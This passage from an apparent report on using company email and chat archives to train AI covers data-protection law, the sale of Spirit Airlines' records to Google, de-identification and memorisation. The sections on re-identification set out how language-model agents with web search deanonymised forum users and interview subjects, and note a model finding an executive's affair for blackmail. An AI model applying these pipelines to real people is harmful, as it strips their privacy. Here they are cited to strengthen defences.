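Messages also describe people who never worked for the company, such as its customers. A company may own an account manager's mailbox and still owe confidentiality to the customers who appear in it, and asking staff for permission does not obtain those customers' consent.

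### European data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified, including a work email address and the messages sent from it. It applies to organisations based in the EU and to some outside it. A collector in California who buys the email of a company with a Dublin office should assume that at least the seller has to follow the GDPR for that office.

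The GDPR requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. Consent is one, but European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse an employer's request, so consent at work is often invalid. Legitimate interest is the likelier basis, and it requires the organisation to name a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it. Large mailboxes also contain data about health, religion and union membership, which needs an additional justification.

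A separate requirement is that a company that collected messages to run its business may reuse them only for a compatible purpose, unless it has consent or a specific law allows the reuse. Relevant factors include how closely the purposes are connected, what the people involved would have expected and what safeguards apply. A company can reasonably argue that training its own scheduling assistant on its scheduling emails is compatible, but the argument is weaker for selling the same emails to an outside AI developer.

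In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that an AI model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify the people in the training data or extract their data by asking it questions. The Board accepted that legitimate interest can justify training in some cases. It also warned that unlawful training may make later use of the model unlawful, unless the model is anonymous.

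In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a European banking authority had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, replaced their names with codes, and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. It also held that an opinion is information about the person who expressed it, and that the authority should have told people about the recipient when it collected their comments. Under this reasoning, the GDPR might not apply to a buyer of de-identified email, while the seller would still be subject to it and have to justify the sale.

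In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to take a similar approach and to state that AI development can be a legitimate interest. A collector should check which parts have become law before relying on the proposal.

Data protection law also covers text that people posted in public. In April 2025, Ireland's regulator opened an inquiry into whether X lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train the Grok models (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*). Training on public mailing lists and issue trackers raises the same question on a smaller scale.

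### Recorded calls and meetings

Recording speech may also require consent. US federal law generally allows a recording if one participant agrees, but California and several other states require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree. A call between two states may have to satisfy the stricter rule.

People who agree to be recorded don't necessarily agree to AI training. When a support line announces that it records calls "for quality and training purposes", most callers would take "training" to mean teaching staff. A collector should therefore obtain the exact wording that callers heard and the date the company started using it.

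Two American cases concern recording by an outside company. In one, callers to several businesses sued Google because its software had processed their calls. In February 2025 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that Google could count as an eavesdropper if it was able to use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did so. The judge did not decide whether Google had broken the law.

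The other case began in August 2025, when a man without an Otter account sued Otter.ai, whose software joins online meetings and transcribes them. He alleged that the software recorded him without his consent and that the company used such recordings to train its systems. Whatever the outcome, the person who invites a transcription service to a meeting usually cannot consent for everyone else. A collector should treat transcripts from such services as unusable unless every participant agreed to the recording and to training.

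### Terms set by the software company

A company may own its messages but be unable to extract them in the way a collector wants. In July 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce, Figma and other makers of business software had limited AI startups' access to customers' data, even when the customers gave permission. Slack, which Salesforce owns, changed the rules for its programming interface in May 2025 to prohibit outside developers from exporting messages in bulk through it and from training language models on the data they obtain.

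A company that uses Slack can export its own workspace data, within the limits of its plan and contract. A collector should ask the company to run the export itself and to confirm in writing that its contracts allow the transfer. This also avoids collecting private messages by accident, which can happen when an outside tool has access to a whole workspace.

### The trade in company archives

Few work records are public, so AI developers have begun to buy private ones. Failed companies are a natural source because they need money and no longer have a business to protect. Forbes' *AI's New Training Data* describes how Shanna Johnson closed cielo24, a transcription and captioning company, with help from SimpleClosure, a startup that handles the paperwork for closing businesses. The company records sold included 13 years of Slack conversations, email, files and Jira tickets.

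cielo24 received "hundreds of thousands of dollars", which Johnson said allowed her to pay the company's bills and close it tidily. SimpleClosure's chief executive describes demand from AI companies as a gold rush. The firm is building a marketplace called Asset Hub, parts of which were still being tested when Forbes reported on it, because removing personal details is difficult. Gizmodo, summarising the Forbes report, gives a top price of $100,000 in one place and hundreds of thousands in another, so cielo24 may have done better than most sellers.

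Many buyers are intermediaries that supply AI developers. One of them, micro1, sells training data and simulated workplaces. Shao (2026) reports in *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* that micro1 told a court it had completed more than 50 data deals in 45 days, but did not disclose the sellers, the prices or its customers. Turing, another supplier, bought the code of between five and ten failed startups, paying tens of thousands of dollars on average. According to Constantin, SpaceX has also held informal talks about buying customer and operational records from troubled or defunct startups to train Grok.

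Individuals also receive offers. Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI Company Wanted to Buy My Reporting Notes* describes one from Handshake, a job-search company that also works for eight AI developers. Handshake offered the reporter Jules Roscoe $1,000 per "case", or at most $20 a document. A case is at least fifty documents that follow one story from the first pitch through notes, drafts and the editor's comments to any correction. Handshake said it wanted the material to test AI on professional work. Roscoe took the meeting out of curiosity and saw no ethical reason to accept.

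In its message, Handshake called the progression from draft to published piece to correction the most useful thing a newsroom holds. The patch histories described earlier are valuable for the same reason. The offer suggests that buyers will pay far more for a complete, checkable episode than for loose messages.

The table brings these prices together with the bids for the records of Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that closed in May 2026.

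| Records | Buyer or bidder | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit Airlines archive | Google | $10 million | Judge approved the sale |
| Same archive | micro1 | $12.5 million | Offer |
| Same archive | Mercor, a data supplier | $7.5 million | Losing auction bid |
| cielo24's 13-year archive | AI training market, through SimpleClosure | "Hundreds of thousands" | Sold |
| Failed startups' code | Turing | Tens of thousands each on average | Five to ten purchases |
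| One reporter's documents | Handshake | $1,000 for at least 50 | Offer |

Shao concludes there is no reliable market average. The figures mix completed sales with offers, and sellers who got little money have less reason to say so. Nearly all of the trade is private, so outsiders can't check what the staff of these companies knew or whether anyone removed their details. WIRED's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails* reports that virtually all the data companies say no personal information enters AI models, and that critics doubt this. Unlike the private sales, Spirit's was handled by a bankruptcy court, so the contracts and objections became public.

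### What Spirit had to sell

Google won the auction for Spirit Airlines' records on 14 August 2026. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) cites a court filing that said Google planned to use the records to improve its products and AI models. The archive held about 100 million emails and 500 million workplace chat messages from Microsoft Teams.

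Ten million dollars for 600 million messages is about 1.7 cents each. The messages alone cost less than that, because Google was also buying documents, calendars, spreadsheets and, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), about 30 million lines of software code. But Google pays separately for de-identification, and each cent per message spent on that would add $6 million to the total.

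A collector of routine cooperation would also discard most of the messages. Suppose an average episode takes six messages and one in a hundred is complete, shows friction and has a clear ending. The archive would then yield a million episodes at $10 each, before the cost of cleaning and selecting them. These proportions are guesses, but they show why the price per message is a poor guide to the price of usable data.

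The sale excluded 97.5 million passenger profiles and about 50 million loyalty programme records, but at first it excluded little staff data. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji list payroll records, tax forms, time cards and employee data going back to 1986.

The original agreement also gave Google considerable control over de-identification. Constantin (2026), in *Spirit Airlines data*, found that the third party doing the work had to be chosen by Google or acceptable to it. Google would pay, could comment on the process, and had to be reasonably satisfied with the result. Constantin calls this standard commercial drafting, though it is hardly an independent check on the de-identification.

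Another clause required the process to preserve "referential integrity across the data set", meaning the links between records. If a code replaces Dana's name in one email, the same code has to replace it everywhere. Without these links, a coder reading an episode can't tell whether the person who promised the file is the one who sent it. But the links also let somebody assemble everything the archive contains about one person, and a few unusual facts may then be enough to identify that person.

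### The flight attendants' objection

The Association of Flight Attendants, the union for Spirit's cabin crew, objected within days. Its central complaint was that the agreement protected almost all customer data but not most staff data, such as time cards, travel records and tax forms. In the court filing, quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google*, the union described the sale's privacy rules as "consumer-facing" and its contents as "disproportionately employee-facing".

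American bankruptcy law encourages this imbalance. It provides for an independent reviewer, called a consumer privacy ombudsman, when a bankrupt company wants to sell certain personal information. But this covers only information that people supplied to obtain a product or service for personal, family or household use, which excludes employees' records. The ombudsman in this case, Lucy Thomson, recommended approval once the parties had dealt with the risks to Spirit's 97 million customers. According to EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026), her review did not assess the risks to employees or third parties.

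The union also worried that someone could still reconstruct information about individuals or small groups from the linked records, according to CWA, its parent union. At an airline, a small group could be the six mechanics at one base or the crew of one delayed flight. Shao reports that the pilots' union said some safety records should stay confidential even after de-identification. People report their own mistakes more readily if they trust that the report will be used only for safety, and a later sale could damage that trust even if nobody identified the writer.

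In October, 121 members of Congress joined the dispute with a letter arguing that removing names and email addresses "does not necessarily make a dataset anonymous" (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*).

micro1's rival bid shows that a buyer could offer more safeguards at the outset. It proposed to exclude sensitive employment records, destroy the raw employment records after processing, keep the data in the United States and give an independent reviewer a 1% sample of the de-identified material. If the sample covered messages evenly, that would be six million messages, so software would have to do most of the checking. The company also planned to pass the data on to AI developers that it did not name in its filing, which makes its promises harder to follow up.

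### The settlement and the judge's approval

The union withdrew its objection on 9 November after Google and Spirit accepted new terms. Association of Flight Attendants-CWA's *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026) calls the result "an historic win" and credits a coalition of unions and public interest groups.

The new terms exclude whole categories of records. *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (Vasile, 2026) lists medical files, drug and alcohol test results, performance reviews, payroll information, and grievance and arbitration filings. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) adds safety and disciplinary records and identification documents. Google still gets most of the data it wanted, including the emails and chats.

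Collectors of routine cooperation lose very little through these exclusions, because grievances and disciplinary files record disputes that went badly enough to become formal, which are the least typical part of working life. However, the exclusions do not remove the hospital message, which is in a chat rather than a medical file. Protecting everyday messages still depends on de-identification.

*Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (Shepardson, 2026) describes the other safeguards. An independent agent, chosen in consultation with the unions, will review the de-identified data. Google must process the data in a secure environment, keep it confidential and make no attempt to re-identify anyone. EconoTimes reports that the terms also bar Google from profiling employees.

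Judge Sean Lane approved the sale at a hearing in New York on 17 November. Smalley quotes a court filing in which Lane found that the procedures for preparing the data comply with applicable data protection laws. This finding offers limited support to the next buyer, because the main objector had settled and the judge did not have to decide whether a company may sell its employees' messages against their will. Lawyers had said in Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection* that the objection raised novel legal questions, most of which remain open.

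The union had made its withdrawal conditional on a written order that closely matched the version it had filed. In the original deal, Google had promised not to re-identify people, and Ars Technica's *Flight attendants freaked out* (2026) reported that later recipients would supposedly face the same restriction. But Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji had pointed out that, under contract law, workers who are not parties to an agreement generally can't enforce it. If the promise is in a court order, the union has a better chance of getting a judge to act on a breach.

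### The sellers' case and the workers' case

A bankrupt company has a duty to raise as much money as it can for its creditors, and Spirit gave this as its reason for the sale. The flight attendants who objected to the sale said they were still owed holiday and sick pay, which would make them creditors too, though a sale doesn't guarantee that any of the money reaches them.

Sellers can also argue that nobody needs to be harmed. Google said that it did not want personal information and that a third party would exclude or de-identify it before Google received anything. If that works, the buyer learns how an airline reschedules a crew without learning who the crew were. Johnson of cielo24 said it was "cool" to think the company's data could live on and help other people. This argument has some merit, because an archive that nobody buys will probably be deleted, and very few records exist of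 how ordinary work gets done.

The workers' case is partly about consent. The union's president, Sara Nelson, said of the original deal, "We did not and do not consent". De-identification reduces the risk of harm but doesn't replace consent. Someone may reasonably object to having their messages used to build a system that could do their job, and the later safeguards don't address that objection.

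Workers also have reason to doubt that the protection will last. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a company that sells privacy products, told Smalley that whenever anyone copies, licenses or leaks such a dataset, somebody finds a way to connect the details. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the worry is sound, because the ban on re-identification binds Google and would not deter someone who stole the data.

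EPIC's objection extends beyond Spirit. In a brief quoted in The Seattle Times' *Companies are selling worker data to train AI*, EPIC argued that employers who can sell worker data will collect as much as possible and keep it indefinitely. Spirit's staff wrote most of their messages before anyone thought of selling them, but employees who expect a sale may move their candid exchanges to private phones, as people already take sensitive conversations off public lists. Besides reducing privacy, such sales could therefore leave future archives with less of the ordinary talk that makes them valuable.

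The sellers have the better argument about waste, but the workers are more persuasive about who should decide. The Spirit terms are a reasonable minimum for a purchase, but they came from a union with lawyers. Most American workers have no union, so in most sales the buyer would have to offer such terms voluntarily.

### Washington's proposed Worker Data Privacy Act

A Washington state bill, the Worker Data Privacy Act, would restrict employers from selling or transferring workers' data for AI training, including de-identified records (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). The bill's sponsor, Representative Mary Fosse, says that current state law lets employers treat messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs".

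Most privacy law stops applying once data no longer identifies anyone, so sellers concentrate on de-identifying records well. The bill, unusually, covers de-identified records too, so better de-identification would not make a sale lawful. This fits the view that the wrong is using people's work without their agreement, and it avoids arguments about whether a particular archive is anonymous enough.

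The ban would restrict projects like the one described here, because it would apply to a careful collector who wants 5,000 calm exchanges about late files as well as to a broker who wants everything. Wilkins describes the aim as also barring employers from training their own models on workplace messages, which could stop a company from training its scheduling assistant on its own past schedules. An exception for workers who freely agree would preserve the useful cases, provided they could refuse without penalty.

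The bill is only a proposal, and a state law would probably not have protected most of Spirit's staff, who worked outside the state. But a collector who plans to buy records from employees in Washington should expect the rules to change and avoid contracts that assume a sale will remain legal.

### Asking the people in the records

Collectors can ask the staff of an operating company for permission to use their old messages instead of buying a defunct company's archive. Few seem to do this, perhaps because it is slow. Unlike new meetings recorded with permission, where participants know that someone is listening, messages written before the project began cannot have been influenced by it.

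A thread is usable only if everyone in it agrees, which reduces the yield quickly. If each of k people agrees independently with probability p, the thread is usable with probability pᵏ. With 80% agreement, about 51% of three-person threads and about 26% of six-person threads are usable. Episodes that involve many people, such as escalations and handovers, would be lost most often. In practice colleagues influence each other, so whole teams would tend to agree or refuse together, and asking by team should lose fewer threads than this formula predicts.

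Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues. People who remember a bad argument are likely to withhold the records of it, which would make the office look more pleasant than it was. This matters less when collecting examples of good conduct than when estimating how often people behave well.

A request should say what kinds of messages are wanted, what they are for, who will receive them and when training begins, after which people can no longer withdraw. Managers should not learn who refused. Payment seems fair, because buyers already pay companies for the same material. In Europe the collector would often still need a legal basis other than consent, but giving people a real chance to refuse makes legitimate interest easier to defend as that basis.

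The table applies these checks to the main kinds of record. "Buy with conditions" means at least the Spirit terms: excluded categories, an assessor the workers help choose, a ban on re-identification that also binds later recipients, and a way for the workers to enforce it.

| Kind of record | Decision | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed project threads and public-domain chat | Use | Credit, share-alike conditions, and removal of personal details |
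| Mail under a research-only agreement | Use for permitted research; ask before training a product | Whether a trained model counts as derived work |
| Public mailing lists without a licence | Ask the host and main contributors | Reserved rights in Europe; fair use in the United States |
| A working company's email and chat | Ask the staff, by team | Outside senders, customer contracts and the export terms of the software |
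| Recorded calls and meetings | Ask, unless participants already agreed to AI training | The exact notice they heard and the strictest state law that applies |
| A closed company's email and chat | Buy with conditions | Unpaid staff, European offices, and promises made to employees and customers |
| A broker's archive with unnamed sellers | Leave alone until the broker names them | What the staff knew and who checked the de-identification |
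| Medical, disciplinary and confidential safety files | Leave alone | Nothing; routine messages serve the purpose better |
| Hacked or leaked mail | Leave alone | Nothing; later publication does not make the source lawful |

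## Removing personal information while keeping the cooperation

Most of the conditions for buying an archive depend on de-identification, which means removing or replacing the details that show who a record is about. But some of these details are also needed to follow the cooperation in the record.

### What deletion does to an episode

In an invented exchange, Priya writes to Tom on Tuesday, "Tom, could you approve the Hargreaves invoice by Thursday? Lena can't." Tom answers, "It's over my limit too. Ask Marcus, and tell Lena you've asked him." Priya writes to Marcus, "Tom says this one needs you. Could you approve it by Thursday?" On Wednesday Marcus replies, "Approved. Lena can pay it now."

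Crude deletion turns the first message into "XXX, could you approve the XXX invoice by XXX? XXX can't." Tom's answer becomes "It's over my limit too. Ask XXX, and tell XXX you have." If the sender lines are also deleted, a coder can't tell whether the person who finally approves the invoice is the one who had already declined. A correct escalation then looks the same as asking one person until they give in. The deadline is missing too, so the coder can't tell whether the approval came in time.

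Consistent replacement changes Priya to Asha, Tom to Ben, Lena to Nora, Marcus to Victor and Hargreaves to Whitlock in every message. Asha still asks Ben, who still sends her to Victor, and Nora still pays an invoice she could not approve.

Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito (2026) measured a similar difference in *Anonymous-by-Construction*, using 50 of the staged support conversations in ABCD. They asked a language model questions that depended on names, usernames or email addresses. The answers matched those from the original text in 26% of cases when one program deleted the personal details it found, and in 75% when the same program replaced them with other words. They translated the substitutes back before scoring, so the test measures whether the altered text still distinguishes one person from another.

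### The procedure

The first step is to detect the personal information. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026) describes a method for interview material that runs several detectors and combines everything they find. Detection is easier in email because the headers list senders and recipients, and software can search the messages for those names and their short forms.

The software then has to decide which mentions refer to the same person. *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) tests one method on Enron mail. The method puts each name in lower case, strips titles and punctuation, and uses a secret key to compute a replacement. "Dr. Weber" and "weber" therefore get the same replacement, but "Weber" and "Kay Weber" get different ones even if they are one person. Two unrelated people named Weber may also get the same replacement. *Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical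 Documents using Graph-Based Approach* (2026) calls the first error identity fragmentation and the second identity merging. Merging Lena with Marcus would damage the invoice thread in the same way as deletion.

The Spirit contract preserved links between records across the whole archive, but a collector of episodes needs links only within each episode. Someone named Dana can be renamed Mara in one episode and Ruth in the next, which makes it much harder to assemble everything she wrote. The collector should join all the threads of an episode before replacing any names, store the list of replacements separately from the text, and destroy the list once the checks are finished.

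*SHIELD* (2026), a collection of clinical notes, shifts all the dates in one patient's notes by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, so the intervals stay correct. Offices can adapt this method, but the whole episode needs one shift, because with a separate shift for each person, Ravi's answer could be dated before Dana's question. Shifting by a multiple of seven days keeps Thursday a Thursday, but Ravi's "month end" still makes no sense if the thread moves to the middle of a month. It is probably simplest to drop calendar dates, number the days of the episode, and keep weekdays and phrases like "month end". Place names can be made less specific ("the northern depot" for "the Leeds depot") unless a time difference explains a delay.

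Collectors should discard some threads entirely, including those about health, discipline, union activity or private relationships. Software can help find them. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that a language model could discover an executive's affair in the Enron emails without human help. They were demonstrating blackmail, but a collector can run the same search to decide what to discard. Discarding these threads also removes examples of cooperation, since illness and family emergencies are common reasons for colleagues to cover for each other. In the flight attendant's message about a daughter in hospital, the collector could instead change the reason to "something has come up" and keep the request to swap shifts.

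The last step is to try to identify the people in a sample of episodes. The collector gives the sample to a language model with web search and asks it to name the people. Former employees bound by confidentiality should try as well, because they remember things that no website mentions. If either succeeds, the collector removes whatever gave the person away, looks for similar details elsewhere and tests a fresh sample. This test should come last because the model's search queries can reveal details to the search company.

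### What detectors miss

Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of 600 million messages contains an identifier. Detection that catches 99% of those 60 million messages would miss 600,000, and detection that catches 84% would miss 9.6 million. One in ten is probably too low for email, where greetings and signatures are full of names.

Misses also accumulate within an episode. If a thread contains 18 identifiers and the detector finds each one independently with probability 0.99, the probability that it finds them all is 0.99¹⁸, or about 83%. Roughly one such thread in six would keep at least one identifier.

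Published figures for recall, the share of identifiers a detector finds, vary widely. Albanese and colleagues tested Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio, Google's commercial service and a language model running on local computers. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested OpenAI's free detector on customer-support text, among other sources. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Redact or Keep?*, used real tutoring chats from two platforms. The table gives their results, with one figure per platform for the tutoring chats. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real identifiers.

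| Text | Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD support chats | Presidio | 0.56 | Not given |
| ABCD support chats | Google's service | 0.65 | Not given |
| ABCD support chats | Local language model | 0.99 | Not given |
| English customer support | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Tutoring chats | Presidio | 0.82 and 0.91 | 0.15 and 0.30 |
| Tutoring chats | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 and 0.39 | 0.96 and 0.98 |
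| Tutoring chats | Two-stage local system | 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.93 and 0.95 |

For the 0.99 in the third row, Albanese and colleagues told the model to replace names, other nouns and all numbers, including dates. They gave it one message at a time, so nothing ensures that a name or a deadline gets the same substitute in the reply. Their two-model comparison also covers only the details that ABCD's staged records list, such as account numbers and addresses.

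The two-stage system looks like a better design for office mail. Small programs first mark anything that might be an identifier, and a larger model then reads each candidate in context and decides whether to keep it. Context matters because "Riemann" may be a pupil or a piece of mathematics, and offices also have products and projects named after people. A model that had to find everything in a single pass did much worse on long conversations, with one small model's recall falling from 0.54 on the shortest to 0.11 on the longest.

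Developers' own figures can overstate how well a filter will work on new material. OpenAI reports 98% recall for its filter on a standard benchmark, compared with 84% on support text. Uppala found that names were among the filter's weakest categories. On the support text, its combined score for precision and recall was 0.39 for names and 0.98 for email addresses. A smaller model overtook the filter after training on about 500 labelled examples of one kind of English text, so labelling a few hundred messages from the archive may be worthwhile.

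A tool that performs well on average can still miss highly sensitive details. In *REDACT* (2026), Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive details, against 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the Enron emails, Carlini and colleagues found slightly more than 300 passwords with a conventional tool and over 600 with a language model. The model cost roughly $60 to $100 for about half a million emails, compared with $1.50 for the tool. At the model's rate, processing 600 million messages would cost $72,000 to $120,000, and probably less if they were short chat messages. This is a small amount compared with a $10 million purchase.

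Recall also depends on what the test's labellers counted as personal. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled a popular benchmark and required some context for each identifier. In five categories, 59–86% of the items labelled in either version were labelled only in the original. One was "YV9022888" in the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", originally labelled as a passport number.

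Google search data released under European competition law was supposed to be anonymous, but it still contained personal information. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) searched the Irish part of the data for the words "my name" and found hundreds of queries with full names. The anonymization had also missed mistyped email addresses. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) calculates that recall of about 0.88 would keep the risk acceptable under one set of assumptions and 0.976 under another. Those thresholds are for search queries and can't simply be applied to threads in which the same people appear repeatedly.

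Realistic invented names give some protection when a real name is missed, because a reader who sees "Dana" among them doesn't know that it is real, whereas it would stand out among placeholders such as "Person 3". But if "Mara" replaces "Dana" throughout the archive, one message that still calls her "Dana" exposes everything under Mara's name. This is another reason to change the invented names between episodes.

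Selecting episodes before the final cleaning helps more than any improvement to the detector could. A set of 5,000 six-message episodes has 30,000 messages. Under the same illustrative assumptions, 30 of those messages would still contain an identifier. At a minute per message, people could read the whole set in about 500 hours. The first selection would have to happen on the seller's computers because the text is still raw then.

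### How people give themselves away

People can sometimes be identified even after their names are replaced. If an episode mentions the only night-shift mechanic who speaks Portuguese, in the week the hangar flooded, any colleague could name that person. Replacing names also leaves writing habits unchanged, such as a favourite sign-off or an unusual misspelling.

Following up such clues used to take a skilled investigator hours, which gave people some protection. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models remove this protection. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, summarised what each had written, and removed names, handles and links. An agent with web search then correctly named 226 of them (67%), named 25 wrongly and gave no answer for most of the rest.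 Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

In a second test, the attacker started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 forum users. One model summarised each person's writing, a search program picked the 100 most similar candidates, and other models chose one and rated their confidence. When Lermen and colleagues limited the accepted matches so that 99% were correct, the method found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older technique without language models.

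Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link their real profile are easier to find than most. They also tested the agent on interviews in which scientists had discussed their work with AI, after the publisher had removed some details. They judged that the agent had correctly named 9 of 33 scientists, though nobody could fully verify this.

Two of their results are particularly worrying for office mail. At 90% precision, the attack's success rate rose from 55.2% with 89,000 candidates to 68.3% with 1,000, and anyone attacking a known company's archive can use its staff list to narrow the candidates. People who wrote more were also easier to match. Among users who discussed films in two sets of Reddit forums, the attack found 3.1% of those who mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more in both. An employee's complete mailbox gives an attacker far more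 text to match than a single episode does.

Wen and Li (2026, *AgentDoxx*) tested the usual defences against re-identification. They had a model write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, then removed direct identifiers. The best five of fifteen set-ups named 47–48% of the people. Three open-weight models named 15–28% of them without web search, using what they had learned in training.

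Wen and Li tested the defences on 143 interviews that at least one attacker had already solved, so the starting accuracy is high by design.

| Defence | Average accuracy of attackers |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original removal | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names and similar details | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| A trained model picks revealing phrases to remove | 35.1% |
| Plausible false details replace true ones | 34.2% |

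After Presidio's masking, at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews. Presidio looks for fixed categories such as names, but much of what identified people was ordinary wording, such as a role combined with a project and a time period. False details worked better, though some attackers noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. For the phrase-picking defence, Wen and Li trained a small model on records of earlier attacks. The results of the attack test are therefore worth keeping, since each successful attack shows what to remove elsewhere.

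These people all had some public presence, which many office workers lack. False details can also damage an episode. Changing a mechanic's language does no harm, but an agent would learn the wrong lesson if the collector changed who had authority to approve an invoice. The collector can freely alter biographical details but should keep the facts that explain why somebody asked, waited or refused.

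### What a trained model can repeat

A model trained on a private archive can also reveal its contents, even if the owner never shares the archive itself. If the model has memorised a passage, it may reproduce that passage when someone types the words that came before it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts that early attacks recovered hundreds of passages word for word, and that later ones got past the safeguards on commercial models.

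The Enron mail became a standard test because some models had trained on it and researchers could check the answers. In 2022, Huang and colleagues found that models could complete some employees' addresses from the preceding text, but were poor at producing an address from a name alone. Later work has treated such results more cautiously. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) checks outputs against the training text, because models also make up plausible addresses. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) examines how much of the answer the prompt reveals. In its tests of a 13-billion-parameter model, 273 of 307 correct answers were Gmail addresses, most of which overlapped so heavily with the prompt that anybody could guess some of them.

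Language models can still memorise personal information from their training text. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested the Pythia models on 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from the models' training text. Given up to 80 tokens (short pieces of text) from just before each item, the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, including nearly 20% of the email addresses. The smallest reproduced 2.7%. These are old, small models, and estimates of memorisation for training text in general range from 0.1% to 10%, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026).

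Repetition affects memorisation at least as much as size does. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that memorisation rises more than proportionally with the number of copies, and that removing duplicates cut memorised output about tenfold in one comparison. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a text. Email is unusually repetitive because each reply may quote everything before it and each signature repeats a name and phone number. A collector should therefore strip quoted text and signatures before training, and avoid many passes over a small set of episodes.

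### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single unit of the training data, whatever else they know. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one unit. A training method M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible trained models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. Apart from the tiny allowance δ, including a unit can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11% when ε = 0.1, and can multiply that probability by up to about 7.4 when ε = 2. In practice, the training program limits how much each unit can change the model at every step and adds random noise.

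The differential privacy guarantee depends on whether the unit it protects is a message or a person. If the unit is a message, the method protects "I'm at the hospital with my daughter" but not a fact that an airline attendant mentions in fifty messages. The bound for k messages together is kε, so with ε = 2 the bound for those fifty is 100, which gives practically no protection. Making the person the unit covers all fifty, but the noise then has to hide a much larger contribution among far fewer units, since an airline may have hundreds of millions of messages and only thousands of employees. Protecting everything the attendant sent also doesn't cover a colleague's message saying "hope your daughter's better".

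Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) shows how much capability a model can lose when trained with differential privacy. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model this way from the start, on the same mixture of data as the Gemma 2 models. The privacy guarantee applied to sequences of 1,024 tokens, with ε of at most 2. Google put the model's quality at about the level of models trained without differential privacy five years earlier, which is too weak for an agent doing office work.

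A collector could instead apply differential privacy only while training a capable existing model on the archive. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model "private" is misleading, because its original training data remains exposed. But the collector has promised to protect only the archive, so the limited guarantee may be enough. The loss of quality should be smaller too, though the added noise does more harm with 5,000 episodes than it would with a larger set.

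### Three uses of an archive

A model trained directly on the text may memorise personal details. Cleaning the text, removing duplicates and training with differential privacy all reduce this risk, but once the model is public, the collector can't take back any detail it has memorised.

Replacing the archive's text with synthetic episodes based on it can protect personal information, but doesn't always. Attackers identified the people behind the synthetic interviews in *AgentDoxx* because the writing model had used their real details. It is safer to give the writing model only the coding sheet, which records the kind of friction, the responses and the ending, and have it invent the company and the people. It is a separate question whether agents would learn as much from these episodes as from real ones.

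A developer can also use an archive only as the setting for a simulated workplace, where an agent searches old mail to complete invented tasks. Testing an agent there doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can't memorise the mail. If the agent is trained there by reinforcement learning, it may still learn details that it repeats in successful attempts. Copies are a larger risk, because everyone who runs the workplace needs the mail. If a vendor licenses it to ten developers, somebody could steal the mail from ten more places.

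| Use | Exposure through the model | Exposure through copies of the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the text | Highest; lower with cleaning and differential privacy | Moderate; the owner can delete the text after training |
| Synthetic episodes written from the threads | Moderate; real details can carry over | Low if the originals stay with the owner |
| Synthetic episodes written from coding sheets | Low | Low if the originals stay with the owner |
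| Setting of a simulated workplace | None in testing; some if the agent trains there | Highest; every user needs a copy |

Coding sheets are the most defensible use of an archive as large and personal as Spirit's. Direct training makes more sense for a few thousand episodes that people have read in full, or for public project threads whose authors expected strangers to read them.

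## Selecting episodes and turning them into training data

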